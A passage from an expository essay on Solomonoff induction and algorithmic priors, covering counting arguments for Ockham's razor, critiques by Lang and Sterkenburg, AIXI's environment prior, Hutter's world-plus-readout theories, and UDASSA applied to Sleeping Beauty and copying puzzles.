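We can count the programs for each possible future in the same way. Suppose L is 1,000 and two futures are possible. The shortest program that prints our history followed by the first future has 300 bits, and the shortest for the second has 310. There are then about 2⁷⁰⁰ programs for the first and 2⁶⁹⁰ for the second, so the odds in favour of the first are 1,024 to 1. A larger L would give the same odds, because L cancels out. A difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. Hutter concludes that we are most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest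 one that fits our observations, which is a form of Ockham's razor.

The assumptions don't explicitly favour simplicity. About half of all programs up to length L have exactly L bits, so a random choice nearly always picks a very long program. Simple worlds are still more probable because so many of the long programs are padded versions of short ones. Hutter adds that the exact way of choosing matters little. For example, one could first draw a length from any distribution that falls off more slowly than exponentially, then draw a program of that length.

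The count is only approximate, and it hides the fact that nearly as many programs match our history so far and then do something completely different. M includes these because it weights every program. Someone who relied on the single shortest program could in theory go badly wrong, though Hutter says this seldom matters in practice.

A sceptic may also doubt that every computable universe exists. Hutter replies that if we knew only that our universe is computable, before making any observations, it would be reasonable to treat ourselves as being in a randomly chosen computable universe. On this view, equal probabilities express what we don't know, and the other universes don't have to be real.

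### Random code as the least assumption

Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* takes this approach from the beginning and needs just one universe. It assumes only that some program computes our world. Since we don't know which program, Lang treats the code as a series of fair coin tosses. The result is M, which already favours laws with short codes, so he doesn't have to add a preference for simplicity.

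Lang presents this as an answer to Sextus Empiricus and David Hume, who both doubted that anything justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. If coin tosses had chosen our history directly, Sextus and Hume would be right, and nobody could learn from experience. But if coin tosses chose the code instead, we should expect a world with patterns we can learn.

The error bound doesn't depend on the code really being random. Lang points out that an adversary could have chosen our world's program to make prediction as hard as possible, and M's predictions would still converge on the right ones. The adversary could choose a law with a tiny weight, which would allow many errors, but every computable law has positive weight, so the total error would remain finite. The randomness matters only for what we should expect in advance. Without it, we would have no reason to expect a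 simple world, though M would still learn the laws of a complicated one.

Lang says the idea that our world is a random draw from this distribution is probably just a useful model. The choice of universal machine seems unnatural to him, and he isn't sure that the universe is discrete or that anything computes it.

A critic can object that the preference for simplicity enters with the decision to toss coins for programs. As the urn example showed, treating all possibilities alike gives different results depending on what counts as a possibility. Tossing coins for histories also treats possibilities alike, but it makes patterns extremely rare. A defender can reply that programs stand for mechanisms, and that if we think some mechanism produced our world, it makes sense to treat mechanisms alike and derive the probabilities of histories from them. That seems a fair reason to toss coins for programs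 rather than histories, but it already assumes a particular kind of mechanism.

It also doesn't explain why the coin should be fair. If the coin lands on 0 nine times in ten, a program of twenty zeros has a probability of about 12 per cent and the two-bit program 11 has a probability of 1 per cent, so length no longer determines which programs are likely. Yet Sterkenburg points out that biased coins lead to exactly the same family of priors as fair ones, if we consider all the universal machines suitable for each coin. We can therefore describe any member of the family without saying that shorter programs are more probable.

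Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so every program beyond some length must have a lower probability than that, and the same is true for any other positive probability. But this preference is very weak. An agent could still consider longer programs more likely up to a length of a billion bits, as long as the probabilities eventually fall, so this argument doesn't support the rule that each extra bit halves the probability.

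### Does this justify Ockham's razor?

The error bound requires only that each law have a positive weight, and many weightings satisfy that. We could list all the laws and give the i-th a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to one, and the resulting mixture dominates every law, just as M does. If the true law were in millionth place, the total expected error would be at most 28. That is why Lang finds the usual weights, based on Kolmogorov complexity, somewhat arbitrary.

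Still, the complexity-based weights give the best error bounds up to a constant. Hutter notes in his 2007 paper that, for most places on the list, the complexity-based weight of the law in n-th place is not far from 1/n. The complexity-based weights differ substantially from those in the last paragraph when a law is far down the list but its place has a short description. For the law in place 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the weights in the last paragraph give a bound of 1,386 on the total error. The complexity-based weights give a far lower bound, because the number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes very few bits to describe.

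Hutter also says that for most laws, a forecaster can't avoid making a number of errors in proportion to the law's complexity. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ worlds that begin with 1,000 arbitrary bits and then continue with zeros forever, and each has a description of little more than 1,000 bits. Averaged over all these worlds, any forecaster will guess half of the first 1,000 bits wrong. So no prior could have an error bound that is a small fraction of M's for all of them.

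These points show that complexity-based weights are a good choice for someone who wants low bounds. They don't show that simple theories are more likely to be true. Many writers have suggested that the mathematics does show this. In his 2018 thesis, Sterkenburg sets out their argument in two steps and a conclusion:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour simple data, meaning data that short programs can print.
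2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable, because their predictions converge on the true probabilities in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

The conclusion seems to connect a preference for simplicity with success in finding the truth, but Sterkenburg objects that it merely repeats an assumption. Since Solomonoff's predictors are mixtures of all the semimeasures approximable from below, anyone who uses them assumes that some such semimeasure generates the data. "Essentially every case" in the second step means every case where that assumption is true. The argument therefore amounts to the claim that predictors based on an assumption about the world are reliable when that assumption is true. If the assumption counts as a preference for simplicity, then the proof of reliability depends on the world being simple in the same sense.

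Sterkenburg considers the reply that every valid proof draws out what its premises already contain, and that a proof can still be informative if it connects two ideas that had seemed unrelated. The argument might hold if program length were a natural and objective measure of simplicity, but he doubts that it is, partly because the lengths depend on the choice of machine. Any method of prediction also favours data that are simple by some standard, since we can always design a code that gives short descriptions to the strings to which the method assigns high probability.

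In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that the predictors are reliable because they are dominant, and that their dominance has nothing to do with how we describe them. He can't see what Ockham's razor adds to the explanation. This criticism seems right about the error bound, which is a good reason to include every computable law but a much weaker reason to give simple laws more weight. The counting argument and the random-code argument favour simple worlds, but only for someone who already accepts that all programs of the same length are equally likely.

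### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any prior that works everywhere. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready compared methods of finding the lowest value of an unknown function, averaging over all possible functions on a finite set of points with equal probability. They showed that every method that never checks the same point twice needs the same number of checks on average. The theorem gets its name because a method can do better on some functions only by doing worse on others. The result already given for the uniform prior over strings is the counterpart for prediction.

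Hutter accepts the theorems but calls them irrelevant, because a function chosen uniformly at random is almost certainly white noise, and nobody cares where white noise has its lowest value. Assuming that the world has some structure a program can capture is enough to avoid the result. Hutter considers this at least as safe as the assumption scientists already make that classical logic is suitable for reasoning about the world.

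Sterkenburg instead concludes from the same theorems that every learning method has to assume something about the world and will fail where that assumption is false. The assumption that the world has computable structure is very general, but a method that relies on it can still fail in this way. The two authors agree on the mathematics. The theorems don't apply to M because it gives some strings much more probability than others, and the two differ on how safe that weighting is.

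### Worlds that no program computes

Quantum randomness doesn't by itself make the bet unsafe. If atoms decay at random, no short program could print the exact times, but the error bound requires only a program that calculates the probabilities, which physicists can do. On a run of truly random bits, M comes to give each bit a probability of about 1/2, and someone who knew the law could do no better.

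An agent with this prior can also detect order in data that looks random. Hutter gives the example of a string that looks like coin tosses but is the number π in binary. The coin-tossing law has a very short description, but it gives the first t bits a probability of only 2⁻ᵗ. The law that computes π has a longer description but predicts every bit correctly. It becomes the more probable law once the string is longer than the extra description. If quantum events came from a hidden rule of this sort, as Schmidhuber believes, an agent using M would eventually find it.

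A harder case is a law whose probabilities no program can calculate. Suppose a coin lands on heads with probability θ, where θ is a number whose digits no program can print. No law in M's mixture matches this coin exactly, but Hutter's 2007 paper shows that M still predicts it well. Laplace's rule for coins of unknown bias is computable, and it converges to any bias, including θ. M dominates Laplace's rule, so it does at most a constant amount worse. The bound on M's total error is no longer fixed, but it grows slowly, roughly as half the natural logarithm of the number of tosses. That is about 7 after a million tosses and 14 after a trillion, plus a constant.

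Hutter generalises the result to cases where no program can compute the true law. If some computable method of prediction has an average error that tends to zero as the history grows, then M predicts equally well, apart from a constant.

This suggests a way to defend M without assuming anything about the world. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature isn't bound by the limits on computation that statisticians face. Sterkenburg considers the reverse point, that people can use only computable methods of prediction even if nature is incomputable. An agent could then settle for a prior that does about as well as any computable method, whatever the world is like. He compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach admitted that we can't prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method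 does.

The proof needs only the first two steps of the error bound, neither of which requires that μ generate the history. Suppose a forecaster who gives probability p to the bit that then occurs gets a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits. The penalty is zero if p is 1, one bit if p is 1/2, and about ten bits if p is 1/1,000. The total penalty for a string x is log₂(1/M(x)) for M and log₂(1/μ(x)) for a forecaster who uses μ. Since M(x) is at least w × μ(x), M's total is higher by at most log₂(1/w). If μ has a 1,000-bit description, M's total is at most 1,000 bits higher over the whole of history.

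The limit holds for every individual string, not just on average, and this includes strings that no program can print. In a world where every second bit is 0 and no program can predict the others, a forecaster who knows this pattern and gives each of the other bits a probability of 1/2 has a total loss of 500,000 bits over the first million. If describing the pattern takes 1,000 bits, M's loss is at most 501,000. However, the limit applies only to the total loss. Sterkenburg warns that on some strings a particular rival's predictions may converge on the correct bits while the combined predictor's do not.

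The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined finding a box that tells us, for any program, whether it will ever halt. No program can do this, so no computable law describes the box. After checking thousands of its answers, we might reasonably conclude that it is always right. An agent that starts from M gives that hypothesis zero weight, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

The effect on the agent's predictions depends on what the box prints. Suppose it goes through the first million programs in order and prints a 1 for each one that halts and a 0 for each one that doesn't. We can describe this string briefly by giving the number of programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits, and a routine that runs all million in parallel until that many have halted. The rest will never halt, so the routine can then print all the answers. If the whole description takes 600 bits, M gives the correct answer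 a probability of 1/2 or less at most 600 times in a million. The agent would therefore predict nearly all of the box's answers, even though it could never believe the truth about the box.

Now suppose that the box prints the binary digits of the probability that a random program halts, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin called Ω. Anyone who knew which programs halt could work out these digits. No program can compress them by more than a fixed amount, so M does essentially no better than someone tossing a coin. No computable forecaster does better in the long run either, so the argument that M matches every computable method still holds, but the agent can no longer believe the correct explanation.

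One response is to widen the prior. In his 2000 paper, Schmidhuber also considers machines that can go back and change their output, as long as each bit eventually stops changing. He calls a world describable if some finite program generates it in this way. The halting box is describable because a machine can first write a 0 for every program and then change it to a 1 if that program halts, so each answer changes at most once. The digits of Ω are describable too. In general, though, nobody looking at the output can tell whether a given bit is final. A prior based on such machines could give Dai's box a positive weight, but it would be even further from computable than M is.

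The wider prior also has gaps. Most infinite strings remain indescribable, because there are still too few programs, and one could imagine a box that predicts which of the new machines' bits will settle. Sterkenburg traces the general difficulty to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam's argument works like the proof that no program can list all the computable measures. For any computable forecaster, there is a computable string on which it loses at least one bit on every prediction, while a rival that prints the string loses nothing. So no computable forecaster can match all the others, and a predictor that does match them all can't belong to the class of methods it was meant to represent. Allowing machines more powerful than ordinary computers doesn't help, because a version of the same argument applies at every level.

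Sterkenburg concludes from this that there is no universal method of prediction. He also finds little practical guidance in the ideal, because he thinks advice to approximate it amounts to advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to examine the assumptions that their methods inevitably make. Hutter is much more favourable, and holds that the theory solves, avoids or eases many of the foundational problems of prediction, though anyone applying it has to compromise. Sterkenburg's conclusion counts against calling M the one rational prior for every possible world, but it doesn't affect the guarantee that, in any world, M's total log loss will be at most 1,000 bits more than that of any rival with a 1,000-bit description.

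## How does a prior over worlds differ from a prior over sensory data?

In the case for M as a prior over universes, the string was a world's whole history, but an astronomer has only a record of what reached her eyes and instruments. The world prior is M applied to world histories, and the sensory prior is M applied to observation records. The mathematics is the same, but a hypothesis is a program that outputs a world's history under the first prior and an observer's data under the second.

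Under the world prior, a hypothesis is a program that prints a world's entire history, or a law that might generate one. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, for example, treats universes as infinite sequences of bits and uses M as the probability measure on them. The sequences may encode observers, but the definition does not specify one.

Under the sensory prior, a hypothesis is a program that prints what one observer senses. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that, for real data, such a program contains a description of the universe and of the observer's location in space and time. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, sees this as a problem for defining probability by Solomonoff's method. We expect the laws of nature to be simple, but if Matolcsi applies the method to his own observations, it also gives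 more weight to locations that are simple to describe, which is a much less familiar idea.

An observation string can be defined in more than one way. Hutter suggests that, for a human, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves are equivalent to the robot's camera signal. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the nerve signals stay the same, and uses successive states of the whole brain instead. Lang adds that nobody knows how to relate conscious perceptions to strings of symbols. The arguments below require only that the string get longer as the observer experiences more.

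### AIXI's prior

AIXI, the idealised agent, has a sensory prior that also takes actions into account. At each step t, it chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. It chooses its actions to maximise its expected total reward.

AIXI's hypotheses are called environments. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines an environment ν as something that takes a sequence of actions and returns a semimeasure over sequences of percepts. Here ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability of percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes actions a₁…aₜ. A percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds this condition into the universal machine, which reads the actions only up to step t before it produces eₜ.

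The prior is a mixture of all the environments that a program can approximate from below. Each has a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets out:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all environments ν.

As with M, we can replace the sum over probabilistic laws with a sum over deterministic programs, each weighted by two to the power of minus its length. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves this and shows that any two universal mixtures of this kind agree up to a constant factor.

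Suppose an agent can press a button or wait, and sees whether a lamp is lit. The lamp starts off. In the latch environment, each press toggles the lamp, which then stays that way until the next press. In the doorbell environment, the lamp is lit only on steps when the agent presses the button. If the shortest program for the latch has 20 bits and the one for the doorbell has 18, the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the doorbell. The agent presses once and the lamp lights. Both hypotheses predict this, so the odds stay the same. If the agent then waits and the lamp stays lit, this rules out the doorbell and leaves only the latch.

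Neither hypothesis includes wires or a battery. Two rooms with different wiring are the same environment if their lamps respond identically to every sequence of presses. In the version of the prior in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an environment's weight is the sum of the contributions of all the machines that compute it. A world string, by contrast, would include the wiring.

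An environment also leaves out the agent. *On the Computability of AIXI* notes that ν is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. The environment gives the probability of a percept after a press, but not the probability that the agent will press. A world string contains the agent's body and everything the agent does, just as it contains the lamp.

### World programs and readout programs

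Hutter's 2010 paper connects the two kinds of prior. It begins by describing how the known universe grew. A young child thinks of itself as the centre of the world. Ancient astronomers put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus put the Sun there, which made the Earth one of several planets. The Sun then turned out to be one star among billions in one galaxy among billions. Each step helped explain more of what people saw, but it also raised a new question, such as why we live on this planet and not another.

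Hutter concludes that a theory of everything is incomplete until it locates the observer. His complete theory has an objective part, which is a world program q, and a subjective part, which is a readout program s. The universal machine runs q and prints a world string. It then runs s, with the world string as an extra input, and prints an observation string o:

o = UTM(s, UTM(q)).

The readout program specifies where the observer is, which way it faces and what it can detect. Leuenberger points out that a readout can perform any calculation on the world string, not just copy a stretch of it.

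In the world of three lamps, the world string begins 100010001100, in blocks of three bits. For an observer who sees only the middle lamp, the readout program copies the second bit of each block, so the observation string begins 0100. For an observer who sees only the first lamp, the world program is the same, but the readout program copies the first bit of each block, so the observation string begins 1001.

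A world string may be infinite, so the readout program can't be run only after the world string is finished. Hutter instead alternates between the two programs. The readout runs until it needs a bit that the world program hasn't yet printed, and then the world program runs until it prints that bit. If it never prints the bit, the observation string is incomplete.

To choose a theory, take all the pairs (q, s) whose observation string begins with the data so far, and select the pair with the smallest value of

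length(q) + length(s).

Running the selected pair for longer forecasts what the observer will sense next. The rule keeps only this pair, whereas a Bayesian would keep all the pairs and give each a weight of 2^(−length(q) − length(s)).

Hutter applies the rule to the astronomical tables available in 1600. An Earth-centred world program describes the planets more or less as astronomers see them, so its readout is simple. A Sun-centred program needs a longer readout to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions in our sky. If both fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred theory would be better only if its world program were shorter by more than the extra length of its readout. Neither fits perfectly, so Hutter adds the length of a table that corrects each theory's errors. The Sun-centred theory is more accurate and so has a shorter correction table, which makes it clearly superior.

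### A world that contains everything

A simpler test would dispense with the readout and require only that the world contain the observer's data somewhere. Hutter shows what goes wrong with a world he calls "All-a-Carte". Write the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111 and so on, and join them into one endless string:

11011100101110111…

A very short program prints the All-a-Carte world. This world contains every finite string of bits, because putting a 1 in front of any string gives a number on its list. It therefore contains a record of our universe up to today and of everything any observer has ever sensed.

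By comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics, together with gravity, would fill about ten pages, or roughly 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). If the All-a-Carte program takes 200 bits, the world prior favours All-a-Carte over our universe by a factor of about 2^159,800. Hutter suspects that the shortest program for physics may be only a tenth as long, which would still leave a factor of about 2^15,800.

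These are the odds before any evidence. Learning only that the observer's data appear somewhere in the world doesn't change them, since both worlds contain the data. The observer would have to conclude that it almost certainly lives in All-a-Carte, where it can predict nothing. If x is the data so far, All-a-Carte's string contains x followed by a 0 and x followed by a 1, each infinitely many times and, in the long run, equally often. Hutter calls All-a-Carte a theory of nothing. An endless series of coin tosses has the same defect.

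The correct condition is that the readout's output begins with the data. All-a-Carte is an endless list of numbers, and its readout has to find where the data appear on that list. The position of the data is given by the number that represents them, so the readout must contain either the data themselves or a program that calculates them. If it contains the data, the theory is no shorter than the record it was supposed to explain. If it contains a program, that program is the real theory, and the list adds nothing.

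A less absurd case is the multiverse of Schmidhuber's Great Programmer, in which one short program runs all the others and interleaves their outputs in a single string. A readout for this multiverse must specify which world the observer is in, so it must contain the world program q, s, and a short routine for separating that world's output from the rest. The multiverse theory is therefore longer than the pair (q, s) by a fixed number of bits. Hutter regards the multiverse alone as a theory of nothing, but considers it nearly as good as any ordinary theory once its readout contains that theory.

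The same applies to proposals by physicists. Lee Smolin suggested that black holes produce new universes with different properties. Hutter says this proposal explains why a universe like ours exists but predicts little until someone specifies which universe is ours.

### The cost of a location

Locating an observer within a universe like ours seems to take few bits. Hutter starts with the Sun. There are about 10¹¹ galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, and he triples the product to allow for stars that have already died. If we number the stars in the order they formed, the Sun's number is one of about 3 × 10²² and takes 75 bits to write. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, compared with 160,000 for the laws of physics.

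These figures show why a theory that describes a large universe can be good. Ten times as many stars would add only three or four bits to the Sun's number, so even a small simplification of the laws can outweigh an enormous increase in the number of places where we might be.

However, Hutter's figures cover only the numbers on the lists. The readout also needs instructions for recognising a star, a planet and a person in the world string, and for extracting the signals in that person's nerves. Hutter leaves the observer's powers of perception out of this estimate, and those instructions could easily be longer than 111 bits. A good landmark may shorten the address, though. Matolcsi suggests finding the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which as far as he knows was in an experiment on Earth, and giving a distance and a time from there.

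The bits needed to locate the observer also raise the error bound. In a deterministic world, the world program and the readout together generate the observation string. Each bit used to locate the observer adds at most one to the number of times the sensory prior can give the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less. Hutter's 111 bits therefore add at most 111 to that number, however long the observer lives.

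Describing an observer through a world takes far fewer bits than describing the observer directly. Leuenberger cites an estimate that a human brain can store at least a petabyte, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and expects a randomly assembled human-like mind to need a description of roughly that size. But someone who actually lived can be described far more briefly by the laws of physics and a rule for reading that person out of the world. Matolcsi notes that if no such description were shorter than his raw observations, he couldn't predict anything.

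Leuenberger assumes for simplicity that physics is deterministic. If it isn't, some random events will affect what the observer senses, and the theory has to account for them. Hutter lets Q(u) be the probability of a world string u, and S(o | u) the probability that the observer senses o in that world. The theory as a whole then gives the observations a probability of

P(o) = Σ S(o | u) Q(u), summed over all world strings u,

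and its total length is length(Q) + length(S) − log₂ P(o).

Random events that don't affect what the observer senses don't lower the probability of its observations, because the sum includes all the histories that differ only in what it doesn't sense. Suppose a law produces a million random bits and the observer senses ten of them. Each complete world string has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) under the law, but any particular ten-bit observation has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, so the randomness adds only ten bits to the observation's description length.

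### Two worlds that fit the data

The world prior and the sensory prior can disagree. Suppose an observer's data fit two worlds. World A has simple laws and a vast number of galaxies, so finding the observer takes a long readout. World B has extra laws that limit it to a single galaxy, where the observer is in a conspicuous place.

| | World program | Readout program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 bits | 30 bits | 130 bits |
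| World B | 120 bits | 5 bits | 125 bits |

If we ignore all other programs, the world prior gives world A a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and world B a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, so it favours A by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. The sensory prior counts only programs that output the observations, which takes 130 bits with A and 125 with B, so it favours B by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

Suppose that the observer's next bit will be a 0 in world A and a 1 in world B. Under the sensory prior, the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 97 per cent. Someone who starts from the world prior and only rules out worlds that don't contain the data would keep the million-to-one odds in favour of A and be almost certain that the next bit will be a 0.

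The difference comes entirely from the readouts. A's readout is 25 bits longer than B's, which multiplies the odds of 2²⁰ in favour of A by 2⁻²⁵ and gives odds of 2⁵ in favour of B. The world prior does not cover readouts, so an observer who uses it to predict their own observations also needs a rule for weighting locations, including those of the observer's exact copies.

### Why a world and a readout add up to the sensory prior

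If we draw both the world program and the readout program with fair coins, the resulting predictions for observation strings match those of M up to a constant factor. Adding a penalty for longer readout programs to the world prior is therefore less arbitrary than it may look.

Let R(x) be the probability that the observation string begins with x when one series of coin tosses supplies the world program and a separate series supplies the readout program. The proof compares R(x) with M(x) in both directions.

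1. Build a single machine that does both jobs. It runs the readout and tosses a coin whenever the readout needs another bit of its program. Whenever the readout needs another bit of the world string, the machine runs the world program until that bit appears, again tossing coins for the program as required. This machine never erases its output, and it prints a string beginning with x with probability R(x).
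2. The universal machine can imitate this combined machine if it first reads a code for it. Let the code be k bits long. Coin tosses spell out the code with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and after that the output begins with x with probability R(x). Hence M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ R(x).
3. For the other direction, consider a readout that copies the world string bit by bit. If its code is m bits long, the coins for the readout spell it out with probability 2⁻ᵐ.
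4. The world string begins with x with probability M(x), independently of the readout. If the readout is the copying one, the observation string begins with x as well. Hence R(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵐ M(x).

M and R therefore dominate each other. Leuenberger uses a similar argument to compare a single random program with a random program plus a randomly chosen position in its output.

In terms of log loss, the result means that if k is 300 and m is 20, M's total loss is never more than 300 bits higher than R's, and R's is never more than 20 bits higher than M's, however long the observer lives. Individual predictions can still differ a lot, especially early on, but they can't keep differing in ways that push the gap in total loss past these limits.

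The copying readout makes the second half of the proof easy, but it also limits what the theorem shows. With this readout, the world string is the observation string, so the "world" contains only what the observer senses. Any program that prints the data counts as a world program, however strange it is, so the theorem doesn't show that the most probable explanation of someone's data involves stars, planets and other people.

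In the comments below Matolcsi's post, one commenter doubts that the shortest program for a person's observations consists of the laws of nature and a pointer to the person, because there are so many clever programs that nobody would think of. The commenter imagines someone who saves all their visual data on a hard drive. A program could point to the hard drive and then print zeros, which might be simpler than continuing to follow what the person sees. Matolcsi accepts that something shorter than a world and a pointer is possible but can't think of an example, and the commenter suspects that people couldn't understand the best programs.

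M and R agree up to a constant factor whichever of them is right. If the shortest programs turn out to be unintelligible, R includes them through the copying readout. But comparing worlds A and B would then matter little, because programs that fit neither description would have most of the weight. Hutter suggests that if the best pair for our data instead has a non-trivial world program, one might even count that as evidence that an objective reality exists.

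### Beliefs about what nobody observes

Suppose world A has many galaxies and world B has one, but both give the observer the same observation string forever. The two worlds lead to the same predictions, and no experiment can distinguish them.

The world prior favours A by a million to one, which makes it almost certain that a second galaxy exists. Weighting each world together with its readout favours B by 32 to 1, which gives the galaxy a probability of about 3 per cent. Starting weights usually stop mattering as evidence accumulates, but these figures never change because each new observation is equally probable in both worlds.

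M on observation strings doesn't settle the question, because it assigns probabilities only to what the observer senses, and the second galaxy never affects that. An observer doesn't need an answer to predict its own data, but it does need one if it has preferences about things it will never see.

Looking inside the programs that produce the data may not give an answer, because the same data can come from very different divisions into world and readout. Suppose a program that runs all programs takes 40 bits, a copying readout takes 5, and joining programs takes 10. Here are three ways to produce the observations from world A:

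| What the world string contains | World program | Readout program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 bits | 30 bits | 130 bits |
| All computable worlds | 40 bits | 140 bits | 180 bits |
| Only the observation string | 140 bits | 5 bits | 145 bits |

In the second row, the readout contains the world program and the readout for A, plus the 10 bits that join them. In the third row, the world program contains all of these instead. The lengths are invented, but the differences between the totals don't grow with more data, so we can't choose among the rows by observing more.

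The world prior gives the multiverse 2⁶⁰ times the weight of A, and A 2⁴⁰ times the weight of the bare observation string. Weighting pairs gives A 2⁵⁰ times the weight of the multiverse and 2¹⁵ times the weight of the bare observation string. Someone who weights pairs would therefore believe in A and its galaxies, while someone who relies on the world prior would believe that every computable world exists. AIXI's prior would treat all three as one environment with one weight if they also responded alike to every sequence of actions.

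## How does a prior over worlds become a prediction for one observer?

An observer who starts from the world prior can rule out every world in which nobody has their evidence. Some of the remaining worlds contain several people with exactly that evidence, and an infinite world may contain infinitely many. These people can go on to see different things, so the probability of a world doesn't determine what the observer should expect next. It also isn't obvious that a world with many such people should keep the same probability as a world with one.

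The Sleeping Beauty puzzle involves only two worlds. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first waking before the second. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. Others answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

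In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to use bets to find Sleeping Beauty's probability that the coin landed heads. Suppose that at each waking she wins $2 if it landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. She wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so she breaks even on average, which corresponds to a probability of 1/3. Matolcsi then replaces the money with a piece of chocolate. At each waking, she chooses whether to get it if the coin landed heads or if a random number generator produces a success. Her probability for heads is the success rate at which she has no preference between the two. This rate is 1/3 if eating the same chocolate twice, with no memory of the first time, is twice as good as eating it once. If the repetition adds nothing, the rate is about 0.38. The answer therefore depends on whether an exact repeat of an experience counts as a second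 experience.

### Observer-moments

A proposal called UDASSA counts the repeats. In *UD + ASSA*, a mailing list message, the programmer Hal Finney (2005) assigns probabilities directly to experiences instead of starting with worlds. His later *Summary of UDASSA* credits ideas from Wei Dai, Schmidhuber and Tegmark.

The "UD" in UDASSA stands for "universal distribution", which gives each string the probability that a universal machine outputs it when running a random program. This includes only outputs that end exactly where the string does, whereas M(x) also includes outputs that continue past x. "ASSA" stands for "absolute self-selection assumption". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Finney applies this to observer-moments, which are stretches of one observer's experience too short to contain any perceptible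 change.

Together, the two halves give the rule that the probability that you are now having a particular observer-moment is proportional to the probability that a random program outputs the string encoding it.

Finney strongly suspects that most of this probability comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe in which observers evolve and one that selects an observer for output. These are, in effect, Hutter's world program and readout program. An observer-moment's weight is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q) − ℓ(s)) over all the pairs that output it, where ℓ(q) is the length of the world program and ℓ(s) is the length of the readout program. Finney holds that even exact copies count, because a world with two copies of the same moment has two places to read it from, so more programs output it.

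The rule seems to imply that you are more likely to be a table or the number 3 than a person, because very short programs output the number 3. Finney replies that we should compare only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own. This is reasonable, but it requires a judgement about which strings count as observers, which the universal distribution doesn't supply.

Finney also believes that only information objects exist, including numbers, programs, universes and observers. The rule doesn't depend on that belief. Someone who thinks there is a single, physical world can still be unsure which world it is and where they are in it, and can use program lengths to weigh the possibilities.

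### Copying a person

Suppose a machine scans a sleeping woman, Anna, and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she wakes alone. If it lands tails, the machine makes a perfect copy of her, and both women wake in identical rooms. Let the world programs for heads and tails each be 1,000 bits long. All three possible wakings are the same experience, so the probability of tails depends only on the readouts.

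| How the readout finds Anna | Heads | Tails, original | Tails, copy | Probability of tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a room number, always written with one bit | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits | 2/3 |
| By a random choice among everyone with her evidence | 100 bits | 101 bits | 101 bits | 1/2 |
| By a landmark that is near the original and far from the copy | 100 bits | 100 bits | 103 bits | 9/17 |

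In the first row, each waking has weight 2^(−1,100), and two of the three follow tails. In the second row, the readout needs no extra bit after heads, because only one woman has the evidence. After tails, it needs one bit to choose between two women, which halves the weight of each and cancels the effect of the copy. In the third row, the copy has an eighth of the original's weight, so the odds in favour of tails are 1⅛ to 1. If the coin landed tails, Anna should be 8/9 confident that she is the original.

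A full calculation would add up all the readouts. If the random-choice readouts were two bits shorter than in the table, they would contribute four units to heads and four to tails, where one unit is 2^(−1,100). The room-number readouts would add one unit to heads and two to tails. The probability of tails would then be 6/11, or about 55 per cent.

The first row matches the answer of 1/3 for heads in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, and the second matches 1/2. UDASSA doesn't settle which answer is right until someone finds out which readouts are short, and nobody knows how to do this for a realistic world.

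The same uncertainty affects harder questions about counting minds. Suppose a computer simulates a person on circuits two atoms thick, and an engineer slices it into two working computers with circuits one atom thick. If this turns one mind into two, the second mind should appear at some moment, but any choice of moment looks arbitrary. UDASSA avoids the problem if readouts locate a mind by specifying a layer of atoms. There are then two equally long readouts both before and after the slicing, so the total weight never changes.

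However, a mind on thick circuits then has twice the weight of the same mind on thin ones, though the person can't feel the difference. A simulated person who accepted this might pay to stop the engineer from thinning the circuits. If readouts instead locate the computer as a whole and follow it through time, thickness matters little, but the slicing matters again because the readout must specify which half to follow.

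### Infinite worlds and stray brains

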